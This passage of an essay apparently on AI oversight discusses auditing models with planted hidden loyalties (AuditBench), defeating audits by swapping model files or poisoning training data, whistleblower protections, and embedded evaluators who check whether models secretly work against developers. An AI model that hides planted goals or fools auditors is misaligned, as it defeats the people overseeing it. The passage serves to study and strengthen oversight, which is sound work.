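Researchers have begun to measure how well auditors do. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI agent questions a model over several turns and then predicts what the behaviour is. The agent succeeded most often with tools that rely only on prompting the model and studying its answers, which is encouraging for auditors who can't get a model's weights. But every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so it doesn't test whether an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none.

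Whoever controls the model files could defeat an audit by giving auditors a clean copy while running a different one. Auditors could compare hashes of the two files, but they would need access to the company's servers. They would also want the training records, since an attacker may have planted a hidden loyalty in the model through its training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers this threat. The company's safety team usually reads the audit results first, so auditors need a way to reach the board if they suspect that team's managers.

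Finding no loyalty to anyone in the model would not clear the three executives, because such a model could still do whatever they asked as long as nobody else was watching.

### Staff who report what they see

An engineer may notice that a colleague has moved to a project nobody will discuss. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report concerns. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer accused in it. The law protects these employees when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. It might not cover an accountant who notices an unusual bill for 10,000 chips.

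Managers can stop staff from reporting concerns to outsiders by making them afraid to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even a justified dismissal could frighten staff who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator. Staff could bypass the company's managers by reporting directly to a regulator, though the regulator would need enough expertise to understand the reports.

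### Outside evaluators with internal access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since acted rather differently.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

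| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to a risk assessment employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
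| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and records for six weeks | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers inside the company | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some public findings |

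METR's position at Anthropic is the most useful for finding a group of insiders. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that staff can share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Someone could therefore mention a private project in casual conversation. METR has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter because plotters might try to hide their plans in correspondence with the company's lawyers. Anthropic also regards some information about its computing power as too sensitive to publish, so METR might discover missing chips without being able to say how many, though it could publicly question the redaction.

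OpenAI's assessments focus on model behavior, so they would probably miss misconduct by managers. Thezvi points out that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved as a contact approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would likely deter anyone who wanted to report an executive.

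Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI says in its defence that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The access is reasonable for a first phase but falls well short of what Altman promised.

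Both companies can end these arrangements, because no law requires them. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks, but banks don't choose their examiners. OpenAI often approves individual members of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Business ties are also a problem, since Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

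Evaluators have nevertheless contradicted the companies that gave them access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and publicly said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states whether redactions removed anything important to its findings.

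Comparing companies in this way may become harder. One proposal in the negotiations would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*. This would protect trade secrets, but if a group had members at two companies, an evaluator might see only those at one of them.

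### When the overseers are the danger

A public body that could monitor all AI compute and model access would itself hold great power. Its officials could pass a developer's plans to a favoured competitor, find out which journalists were using AI to investigate the government, or cut off an opposition party's access before an election. A few people who captured this body could learn more about their opponents than an executive at any single company could.

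People with monitoring powers sometimes abuse them. In 2013, the inspector general of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, told Congress about 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. That is a small number, but it excludes any abuse the agency did not discover.

Splitting oversight records among different bodies makes them harder to abuse. One agency might hold chip registrations, another might hold model access records with names replaced by codes, and a court might hold the key that matches codes to names. Misusing the full set would require accomplices in all three. But the split would also slow honest investigations, and it would offer little protection if one leader could appoint and dismiss everyone involved.

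Collecting less data protects people even if every official is corrupt, because an agency that receives only coded totals for large users can't read anybody's questions. But those totals also can't reveal the three executives, whose activity doesn't change their company's total. Finding them takes detailed internal logs. These would be safer with the company, with a sealed copy kept elsewhere that investigators could open after a credible complaint.

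A judge could decide when to open that copy, ask for specific evidence, and limit the search to certain people and dates. But judges in such cases often hear only the government's side, and the American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance has historically refused very few applications. Its defenders say that officials amend or withdraw weak applications before the court rules. Telling the company afterwards would at least let it challenge a search.

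Courts can also act against a company that controls its own evaluators. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant records that an invited assessor can only request.

Routine monitoring should probably use limited data, and anything that identifies people or opens detailed logs should probably require a judge's approval. One agency should monitor the chips, and a different one should have the power to cut them off. In an emergency, the second agency could suspend a job for 48 hours, after which the job would resume unless a judge extended the suspension. The overseers' searches should go into a log they can't edit, with a copy for auditors who answer to the legislature.
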